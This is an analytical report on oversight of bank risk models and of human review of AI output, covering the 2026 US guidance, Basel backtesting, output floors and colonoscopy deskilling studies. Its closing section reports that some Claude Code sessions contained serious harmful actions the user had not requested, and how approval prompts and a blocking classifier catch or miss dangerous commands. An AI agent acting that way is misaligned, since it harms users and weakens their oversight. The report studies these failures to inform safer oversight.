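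Suppose a bank has not reviewed an important scorecard for six years. Before April, an examiner could cite the guidance, which called for an annual review. Now the examiner has to explain why the delay is unsafe at this bank. That is easy if defaults have run far above the forecast. But if the economy has been calm and the scorecard's weakness has not yet shown, the examiner may have little evidence, even though a repair would do the most good then.

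The change is smaller in law than in practice. All three agencies already had the regulations on the status of guidance that the footnote cites, and the 2011 document was never a binding rule either. But Orrick notes industry complaints that examiners applied it more rigidly than the agencies intended, especially at small banks. Some banks probably did annual reviews mainly because they expected an examiner to ask for them.

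### More effort where it matters, or less effort

Supporters think the change lets banks spend their effort on models that can do serious harm. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* contrasts the old guidance, designed to fight the risk of using bad models, with the new guidance, which also recognizes the risk of not using models. A bank that keeps an old, crude method because validating a better one would take a year may hurt its customers and its own finances. CRA found mixed reactions among model risk staff, but thinks many welcome the chance to focus on the models their businesses depend on.

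A hypothetical bank shows the hoped-for benefit of shifting review time to the most important models. It has 300 models and spends ten days a year reviewing each one. Sixty of them affect most of its lending and capital. If the bank cuts reviews of the other 240 to five days each, it saves 1,200 days and can spend 30 days on each important model instead of ten. That would probably catch more of the faults that matter.

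But the bank could also leave the important models at ten days each and cut its validation staff by 40%. The guidance doesn't prevent this, and a manager with a flat budget has good reason to prefer it. The bank also decides for itself which models are material, and the British PRA has already found AI models that a bank had rated as simpler than its own policy allowed.

Critics can also point out that the 2011 standard was written for banks that had just lived through a crisis, and that the agencies loosened it fifteen years later, when many of the people who remembered that crisis had moved on. Lending standards loosen in a similar way as bad loans recede into the past. But the agencies gave reasons for the change, including fifteen years of experience and advances in modelling, so it was deliberate and not simply the result of forgetting. Whether it was a good decision depends on what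 banks do with the time they save.

Supervisors could find out whether banks have redirected or relaxed their validation effort by comparing the hours spent on the most important models, and the number of serious faults validators found in them, before and after April 2026. More hours on those models with no change in total hours would mean banks had redirected their effort, while a fall in both would mean they had relaxed it. Banks rarely publish such figures, and it is too early for the consequences to show up in losses.

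### The gap for generative AI

The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks in several steps, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other kinds of machine learning. A footnote leaves banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems under their general risk management. The boundary is awkward in practice because an AI agent may use a traditional model for part of its work. If an agent collects a customer's documents, runs a scorecard and then drafts the decision, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the agent.

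In April the OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) still described the request as planned when they wrote to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, on 22 July. The agencies had apparently not issued the request by early December.

The letter shows what large banks would probably argue. The two associations want regulators to set requirements in proportion to the risk of each use of AI, avoid fixed checklists, and recognize that banks have limited power over AI vendors. They object to stricter rules for banks than for nonbank competitors. They also report that some firms have found AI agents more accurate than people at overseeing other agents in certain contexts, but the letter gives no figures, and both associations have an interest in lighter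 rules.

Others want the authorities to do more. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. Bowman has asked whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

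Bank examiners began asking about AI without waiting for new guidance. By June 2026 they were doing so in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September the umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Harker's *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

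The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners. The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, in line with an executive order from September. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying each use of AI by what could go wrong and how much authority the system has, instead of by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need more control than a sophisticated one that only drafts memos. The framework also includes testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge, and the OCC plans to update it regularly.

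Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards and creates no new expectations for banks. An examiner can use it to ask how often a bank tests an AI agent, but it sets no required minimum. It could still influence banks, since they tend to prepare for the questions they expect.

### Britain, Canada and the European Union

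Other authorities have drawn the line elsewhere, though many began from the American guidance of 2011. This table is based mainly on CRA's comparison:

| Place | Models covered | AI | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Complex quantitative methods, mainly at banks above $30 billion | Generative and agentic AI excluded | Guidance |
| Britain | Models at banks that use their own models to calculate capital | Included | Supervisory expectations |
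| Canada | Almost any algorithm that turns data into an output, from 2027 | Included | Supervisory guideline |
| European Union | Models used to calculate capital | Machine learning included; a separate law covers AI in general | Binding rules |

The Canadian definition is the broadest, so Canadian banks will have more models to list and review. British supervisors were still pressing banks to fix known shortcomings 20 months after their principles took effect, and the broader definition could create a similar backlog in Canada. The European approach covers fewer models but gives supervisors more power over them. The ECB used that power to restrict models during its review of 65 banks.

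The EU's AI Act adds duties, including documentation, record-keeping and human oversight, for AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 and also cover American banks with customers in the EU. CRA recommends that international banks keep one inventory of models and follow the strictest rule wherever several apply. If they do, the American change may affect them less than it affects banks that operate only in the United States.

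## Arrangements that have kept oversight working

The 2011 American guidance on models lasted fifteen years before the agencies loosened it. The Basel Committee's backtest of trading models has kept the same thresholds since 1996. Most of the people who first ran the test will have left by now, so it is a good case for studying what helps oversight outlast its staff. The test has kept running, but in calm years many banks' estimates were so cautious that it had little chance of finding anything.

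### How the backtest works

A day counts as an exception if the bank loses more than its value-at-risk, which should happen on only 1% of days. Every quarter, the bank counts the exceptions over the latest 250 trading days. If its model is accurate, it will find 2.5 on average.

The count helps determine how much capital the bank needs. Under the 1996 framework, the bank multiplied its value-at-risk by three, and the multiplier rose with the number of exceptions. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, which contains the current rules, applies lower multipliers to a different measure of risk. The largest penalty is still a third of the basic requirement:

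| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Yellow (now called amber) | 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The Basel Committee set each increase in the capital multiplier to correct the error implied by a bank's number of exceptions, the days when its loss exceeded its model's estimate. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the estimate covers the loss on only 98% of days, rather than the intended 99%. If trading results follow a normal distribution, raising the estimate by about 14% would restore 99% coverage. Fourteen percent of the base multiplier of three is about 0.40, which is the increase for five exceptions.

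In 1996, supervisors could waive the increase for a bank in the yellow zone, but the bank had to prove its model was sound. In the red zone, the increase was automatic except in "the most extraordinary circumstances", such as a sudden change in markets that caused many exceptions at once.

### How often the test is wrong

Luck affects the count, so no threshold can separate accurate models from inaccurate ones perfectly. The Committee calculated the chances for models of different quality, assuming that each day's result is independent of the others:

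| Days the estimate really covers | Average exceptions | Chance of green | Chance of yellow | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, while a model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should stays there about 44% of the time. Missing the second model is less serious than its doubled exceptions suggest, because a model with 98% coverage instead of 99% underestimates the loss by only about 12% if results are normally distributed. The test is much better at catching large errors.

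Repeating the count each year also helps. If each year's count is independent, a model with 98% coverage has only about an 8% chance of staying in the green zone for three years. Repetition also causes more false alarms, since an accurate model has about a 29% chance of leaving the green zone at least once in that time.

### The record since 1998

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) provided the first direct evidence on how banks' own models performed. It covers six large US banks from January 1998 to March 2000. Losses exceeded the value-at-risk estimates on fewer than 0.5% of days on average, about half the intended rate. Four of the banks reported values between 1.6 and more than 3 times as large as needed.

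The exceptions were large, and almost all came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. At one bank, losses exceeded the estimate by an average of more than three times the estimate. The backtest counts such a day the same as one when the loss exceeds the estimate by one dollar.

Some of the caution was accidental. Banks included fees in their daily trading results but not in their models, which made losses look smaller and exceptions rarer. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on “How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?”*, called the estimates "very inaccurate" and suggested that banks were also cautious because supervisors penalise them for having too many exceptions but not for having none. However, a higher estimate also raises a bank's capital requirement, and banks that were short of capital tended to report too little trading risk.

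The financial crisis was a harder test. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large US banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. Before June 2007, most had almost no exceptions, which are days when losses exceed the VaR estimate, and their average estimates were roughly twice as large as they needed to be. After that, exceptions occurred on 2.7% to 4% of days at three banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. In a year of 250 days, that is 7 to 25 exceptions, enough for the upper yellow zone or the red zone.

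Over the whole period, the exception rate at four of the five banks was statistically consistent with the intended 1%, because the average combined years when the models overestimated risk with a period when they seriously underestimated it. Counting only the exceptions from the latest 250 days avoids much of this problem.

The estimates took months to catch up with the market. Three of the banks used historical simulation, which applies past market movements to the bank's current positions and uses the loss at the worst 1% as the estimate. With three years of history, about 750 days, that is roughly the eighth-worst loss. Each new extreme day replaces the estimate with only the next-larger past loss, so the estimate can still come from a calmer period until about eight extreme days have occurred.

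The backtest could detect these failures but was poorly suited to preventing them, because it works only after exceptions have occurred. The penalty was also small compared with the errors. The average estimate at the two worst banks was at most 30% of what it should have been, so the estimate would have had to more than triple. The red zone adds only a third to the requirement, although the basic multiplier of three already leaves some room for error.

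*An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found that the estimates became too cautious again after the crisis. *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis* (Tran, Gilder and Joseph) also found that seven banks tended to overstate risk in the period from 2001 to 2014. Overstating risk is the main way the backtest can become a formality. If a bank reports twice the value-at-risk it needs, its true risk can double before it should expect even the normal number of exceptions.

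### Why the backtest outlasts its staff

A bank can't avoid a bad result by neglecting the test. Under the current rules, a day counts as an exception if the bank can't produce its trading result or its estimate, whereas in most model reviews missing data only delays the work. This protects the first step of oversight, which is that somebody checks how the model is doing.

The backtest also makes a problem easy to see, because a new employee can compare two columns of numbers without knowing how the model works or who built it. The higher multiplier helps ensure that someone acts, because a bank in the red zone needs more capital whether or not anyone there wants to raise the matter. At Credit Suisse, by contrast, staff had to ask a valued client for more money after each limit breach, and a committee could put off the discussion for months.

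Banks still need experienced staff to find out what caused an exception. It may be bad luck, or the bank may have recorded an overseas office's positions incorrectly. The Committee's example of a calculation error was a computer that divided by 250 instead of 225. The rules require banks to document and explain every exception, but a bank that has lost its experienced modellers may blame the market each time.

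Later changes to the rules closed some gaps. Since 2013 banks have had to leave fees out of the results they use for the test. They now also calculate what they would have gained or lost if their positions had stayed the same all day, and use whichever set of results produces more exceptions. Each trading desk also has its own test. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, the bank must use a standard formula to calculate that desk's capital.

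### Why loans don't allow the same test

A trading model gets 250 tests a year, but a model that forecasts defaults within one year gets only one, and its borrowers all go through the same economy. The Basel Committee designed its capital formula for loans to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand, so nobody can learn much by counting the years when losses exceed the capital.

Banks can at least test the forecast of average defaults. In the earlier example of 10,000 borrowers, the model expects 200 to default, with a correlation of 0.001 between any two defaults. If the bank wants an accurate model to raise a false alarm in only 5% of years, it has to set the alarm at about 276 defaults. If the true average is 260, a serious error, the number of defaults will still stay below the alarm in about 62% of years.

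Adding up five years of results lowers that chance to about 14%, if the years are independent. By then, however, the bank has been lending on the faulty forecast for at least five years. An automatic penalty after one bad year would often punish banks for a recession, while one that waited for firm evidence would come very late. Overseers of credit models therefore need other devices, even though none of them works as automatically:

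| Device | How it works | What it mainly protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Many banks run their models on the same portfolio | Seeing a fault | Staff time at every bank |
| Rival model | A bank compares its model with a second one | Seeing a fault | Upkeep of the second model |
| Scheduled rebuilding | A bank re-estimates its model on fixed dates | Acting on drift | Validation of each new version |
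| Planted test cases | A manager hides known faults among real cases | Looking and seeing | Reviewers' time, and care to keep test cases out of real decisions |
| Capital floor | A fixed formula sets a minimum requirement | None of the steps; it limits the damage | A requirement that fits some loans badly |

### Comparing banks with one another

EU law requires banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements to run them on benchmark portfolios at least once a year. The European Banking Authority compares the results, and national supervisors investigate banks whose figures differ sharply from the others or are consistently low. Because all banks assess the same portfolios, a bank can't attribute a low figure to having safer customers.

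Comparing different banks' default estimates for the same company can be done without waiting for defaults, which makes it especially useful for loans. Researchers used this comparison to find low estimates at German banks, which no bank's own records would have revealed.

Benchmarking can't reveal an error that all the banks share. O'Brien and Szerszen found that value-at-risk rose together across the five banks in the 2007 crisis because all were slow to adjust. A supervisor who looked only for outliers would have worried about the two slowest and might have accepted the other three, which were also wrong.

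Benchmarking can encourage shared errors, since a bank can avoid questions by moving its estimates closer to the average. The EU directive that mandates it requires supervisors not to cause herd behaviour. Benchmarking also becomes a formality if supervisors accept the same explanation from the same outlier every year.

### Running a rival model

A rival model doesn't have to be complicated to be useful. Berkowitz and O'Brien compared the six banks' models, which tracked thousands of market prices, with a simple one that used only each bank's past trading results. It was a GARCH model, which updates its estimate of volatility every day:

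next day's variance = constant + *a* × today's variance + *b* × (today's surprise)²

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the surprise is the difference between the day's result and the expected one. After a large loss, the last term raises the next day's estimate.

The simple model produced exceptions on about 1% of days, as intended, and its estimates were generally lower than the banks' own. The difference was clearest in the turmoil of August to October 1998. At four of the five banks that had exceptions, the simple model's estimates rose by 80% to 250% from the previous three months, while the banks' own changed by between −20% and +30%.

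In the 2007 crisis, the same kind of model, which uses only past results, had fewer exceptions than the banks' models, and its exceptions did not cluster. But it still had too many, and it overreacted to large single-day losses. It also doesn't use the bank's current positions, so if traders double them this morning, its forecasts can't reflect the change until the gains or losses arrive. The banks' models do use current positions, and at the three banks that performed better in the crisis, those models predicted the next day's volatility well.

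A bank that runs two models learns more from a disagreement between them than from either one alone. JPMorgan might have learned from such a disagreement in 2012, when its new model halved the measured risk. Comparison becomes a formality if both models use the same faulty data, or if nobody decides in advance how large a disagreement requires an investigation.

The current Basel rules turn one such comparison into an automatic test. For each desk, the bank calculates daily gains and losses twice, once with its risk model and once with the more detailed system it uses to value its trades. It then ranks the 250 days by each set of results. If the correlation between the rankings is below 0.70, or the two distributions of results differ too much, the desk can no longer use the model to calculate its capital requirement. To regain permission, the desk has to meet a stricter standard, with a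 correlation above 0.80, and pass the backtest. Unlike the backtest, this comparison can expose a poor model in a calm year, even if the model's estimates are very cautious.

### Rebuilding on a schedule

When Berkowitz and O'Brien did their study, supervisors already required banks to update the parameters of their trading models every quarter. With a fixed schedule, nobody has to prove that a model is failing before the bank updates it. It is also harder for managers to delay an update until a convenient time, such as after a limit breach.

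The best evidence on re-estimating credit models comes from a reconstruction of the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Quarterly re-estimation halved the forecast errors after 2006 without changing the model's design. Costs stay manageable if the bank changes only the parameters and validators can repeat the same tests each time. A new design needs a full validation and may introduce new mistakes.

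But a bank can follow the schedule and still have an outdated model. The five banks in the crisis study refreshed their market data about a month late on average, which is fairly prompt. Their estimates were slow to change because the banks added the new data to years of older, calmer data. A useful schedule therefore has to include a check on whether each update improved the forecasts, and sometimes the bank will have to use a shorter history. For stable models, reviews prompted by a warning sign may be a better use of time than scheduled ones.

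### Planted test cases

Airport security services test their screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The screener doesn't know which X-rays have been altered, but finds out soon after each decision. A bank could do the same by adding invented transactions to its money-laundering alerts, or by giving a validator a copy of a scorecard in which someone has deliberately reversed the points for one characteristic.

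Ordinary performance figures count a missed real case as a false alarm. Planted cases avoid this error because the manager knows the right answer. If reviewers find 240 of 400 planted alerts, the bank can estimate their detection rate at 60%, give or take 5 percentage points. Validators handle far fewer cases, so their detection rate is harder to estimate. If they find 12 of 20 planted faults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

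Planted faults may also help people stay alert. In the baggage-screening experiments, short periods of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms. Banks have published little about whether planted faults improve model review, so this benefit remains a reasonable guess.

The method fails if staff learn to recognise the planted cases. An invented customer with no past transactions is easy to spot, and a team that finds every such customer may still miss real criminals. The cases have to resemble recent real failures, and somebody other than the reviewers' manager should choose them. Most planted cases end when the reviewer reports the fault. To find out whether anyone acts on the report, the bank has to let it continue up the chain and stop it just before it affects a customer.

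### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee's output floor limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with those models and again with standard formulas, and the total it uses must be at least 72.5% of the standard figure.

Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are €100 billion under the standard formulas and €60 billion under its own models. The floor raises the total to €72.5 billion, so at the 8% minimum the bank needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion. If drift or wishful thinking then lowers the models' figure to €50 billion, the requirement stays at €5.8 billion, whereas without the floor it would fall to €4 billion. Unlike validation, the floor works even if nobody has noticed the fault.

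The floor also removes some of the temptation to underestimate risk, because a bank at the floor gains nothing from a lower estimate. But that bank also has less reason to improve its models, and it may prefer riskier loans where the standard formula treats them the same as safer ones that pay less interest. Somebody also has to keep the standard formulas up to date, or the floor can become as outdated as the stress test whose parameters OFHEO never revised.

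The United States is moving away from this design. Its largest banks now calculate two sets of capital ratios and must meet the stricter one, which acts as a floor, according to an FDIC summary republished by Compliance Alliance. In March 2026 the federal banking agencies proposed replacing the two calculations with one (OCC, 2026). Under the proposal, banks could no longer use their own models to calculate capital for credit risk or operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, errors and failed systems.

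For credit, this goes further than a floor, because no default estimate could lower a bank's capital requirement at all. Supervisors might then have less reason to inspect default models, although banks would still use them to decide who gets a loan.

The US banking agencies' proposal keeps internal models for market risk, where frequent data make them easier to calibrate, but rejects an output floor for them, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. The market-risk part builds on the Basel Committee's newer trading rules (Debevoise 2026). Without a floor, oversight would depend more on tests such as the backtest, which did not keep the banks' estimates accurate in 2007.

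The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposals by six votes to one, with Governor Michael Barr dissenting, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. The board is due to vote on the final rules on 10 December 2026, according to Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*. The EU began phasing in the floor in 2025, and the American decision leaves the EU with difficult choices, according to Wilkes (2026), in *Europe's next chore*. European banks have a strong argument for weakening the floor if their American competitors don't have to meet it.

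## Whether people who review AI output stay attentive

Many uses of AI have no backstop like a capital floor and depend on a person to review each output and decide whether to accept it. This person might be a programmer approving an AI agent's commands or a loan officer deciding whether to follow a recommendation. Few studies have followed such reviewers for as long as a year, so there is much better evidence about whether they stay attentive over weeks than over years.

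### Approving a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it needed the user's approval by default before each command or file change. Users could also turn on full auto-approve, which let the agent work through a session without their approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. All of them had joined after 19 September 2025 and the study came out the following February, so it covers five months at most.

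Growing carelessness is only one possible explanation. The default setting required approvals, so some people may have taken a while to switch to the setting they would have preferred from the start. People who reach 750 sessions are also probably those who trusted the agent most to begin with.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the next time the agent stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. But The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

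The interruption rate nearly doubled, but it is a rate per turn, and turns vary in length. If an experienced user's turns contain twice as many actions as a beginner's, interrupting 9% of turns means slightly fewer interruptions per action than a beginner makes. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. About 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures are good evidence that experienced users still watch the agent, but they don't show whether those users would notice a dangerous action.

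### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that they approve without reading, because nearly all commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve most of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are willing to say no, but they may reject a plan only because they want something different.

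For a better test, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers at work may do better. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. The experiment covered single sessions, so it can't show whether reviewers recover by the next morning.

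Anthropic published these results to support a change to its product. Auto mode replaces most permission requests with a separate classifier that automatically blocks risky actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

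Results from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

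Another company, which makes the coding tool Cursor, has reached the same conclusion. In its post *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading requests carefully after they have seen enough of them, but give no figures.

### Doctors working without their AI

Besides staying attentive, a reviewer needs enough skill to find an error without help, and that skill might fade from lack of practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera while AI software marks possible growths on the screen. Researchers measure performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

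*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021. The date of each examination then determined whether the software was used. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

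The drop in the detection rate remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the study was observational, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that this heavier workload could explain the lower detection rate. The number rose mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, so the mix of patients may also have changed.

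Chance may also explain some of the drop. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, fell by 12.1 points, and an unusually good three months is likely to be followed by a more ordinary three. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, although these were rare enough that the study could easily have missed a difference.

Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. This matters for oversight because a doctor who has grown used to waiting for the software's marks can presumably start searching properly again much faster than one who has forgotten how. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose regular practice with the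 AI switched off. The Polish researchers replied that their study was a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

### Two longer studies

Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

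| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither their rate nor the experienced doctors' rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. On average, examinations in the last period took place about two years after the less experienced doctors joined the study and about one year after the experienced doctors joined.

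This doesn't refute the Polish result. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last period, whereas the Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their results are also imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall.

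A Japanese hospital provides a closer comparison because its doctors kept using AI throughout. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,712 examinations between 2021 and 2023, when half of the hospital's examination rooms had the software. Detection in the rooms without it did not decline over the three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those of the 53 doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI. But doctors may have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the software.

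More worryingly, doctors in the Japanese study found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI, as *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out. The letter suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The study did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers' matching missed. If the explanation is right, though, a hospital that tracked only the overall detection rate would not notice the problem.

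All these doctors had learned, or at least begun to learn, to work without AI. The effect on people who learn with it from the start is less clear. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five randomized trials, identifies their later performance without AI as the priority for research.

### What lenders' judgement adds

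An attentive reviewer is useful only if their changes improve the result. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested this with 428 companies that sold goods to other businesses on credit. The companies subscribed to a service whose machine-learning model scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. A randomly chosen half got a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit, and were told to use their expertise and private information.

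Companies with the slider increased their deviations from the model's recommendations by 18% more than the other companies did. Their customers' later payments and credit scores also improved more, but the improvement in credit risk came entirely from customers that were private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. Human judgement made no measurable difference for customers whose information was available to the model online.

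Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, companies with the slider took on worse credit risks but won more sales. This may have been a sensible trade, since the model considered only the risk of late payment, or it may have reflected business pressure to approve too much credit. The experiment was too short to show how the extra risk turned out.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined loans from 2024 at a Chinese lender, where loan officers made the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation and interviewing the applicant. Compared with the AI's terms, the officers' decisions reduced profit by an average of about 0.5% of the money lent, although they improved it in 52% of cases. Officers did better when they used information the AI lacked, such as whether the borrower's family would help. They did worse with complicated applications,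 with borrowers they had personal connections to, at peak hours, and in the half hour before dinner.

These figures cover only approved loans, so they omit any money officers saved by refusing bad loans that the AI had recommended. The study therefore probably understates what the officers contributed. It still shows that accountability only partly solves the problem. After the lender began in July 2024 to judge officers explicitly by how many of their loans defaulted, personal connections did less harm, but fatigue and complexity did more.

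In some kinds of lending, people may add nothing. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with car loans in which an algorithm's decisions earned 10.2% more profit than people's and led to 6.8% fewer defaults. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complex ones, which a lender might be most inclined to send to a person.

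ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. This may work better than urging people to stay alert on a long watch, because a sceptical loan officer can look for a specific reason to reject a recommendation, while telling someone to keep watching a screen gives them nothing new to do.

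### Why better systems are harder to review

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 AI outputs a day. If one in 50 contains a serious error, the reviewer sees an average of two errors a day. If the system improves until one in 5,000 does, the reviewer sees an average of one every 50 working days, and has a 67% chance of seeing none in a month of 20 working days. Since rare errors are easier to miss, the reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of them.

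| | One error in 50 | One error in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a year of 250 working days | 500 | 5 |
| Hours of reading for each error | 4 | 400 |
| Time until the reviewer has met 20 errors | 10 working days | 4 years |
| Errors missed in a year if the reviewer catches 90% | 50 | 0.5 |
| Errors missed in a year if the reviewer catches 20% | 400 | 4 |

An inattentive reviewer of the better system misses four errors a year, compared with 50 for an attentive reviewer of the worse one. The better system therefore leads to less harm overall, unless each missed error does more than about twelve times as much harm. That could happen if users give a more reliable system bigger jobs. In Anthropic's data, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

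But the improvement also makes the review much harder to justify and to check. At $50 an hour, the bank pays $200 for each error the reviewer encounters with the worse system and $20,000 with the better one, so a manager with a flat budget has an obvious reason to cut the review. The manager also can't use real errors to tell whether the reviewer is still paying attention, because with the better system the reviewer encounters only 20 in four years.

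The errors that remain are often harder to recognize, too, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first and automated checks catch many others. Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of the effect. Testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier also blocked, or about 15%, but only six of the 116 that it allowed, or about 5%. A tester and the classifier together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

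Checking a complex piece of work also takes longer. People were involved in 87% of the actions that agents built on Anthropic's models took on the simplest tasks, but only 67% of those on the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Programmers can run software to see whether it works, but Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, and in some fields as much expertise as doing the work. A reviewer with less than five minutes for each output may therefore be able to judge only whether it looks right.

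### From weeks to years

The longest studies found the least decline, but they measured how well doctors search for growths themselves, not how well they decide whether to accept an AI's work. Evidence about accepting or rejecting AI work comes from single sessions and a few months of use, so it is consistent with very different long-term outcomes. A reviewer whose attention recovers overnight might start every day catching 17% of dangerous commands, even after several years, while one whose attention doesn't recover might stay near 5%.

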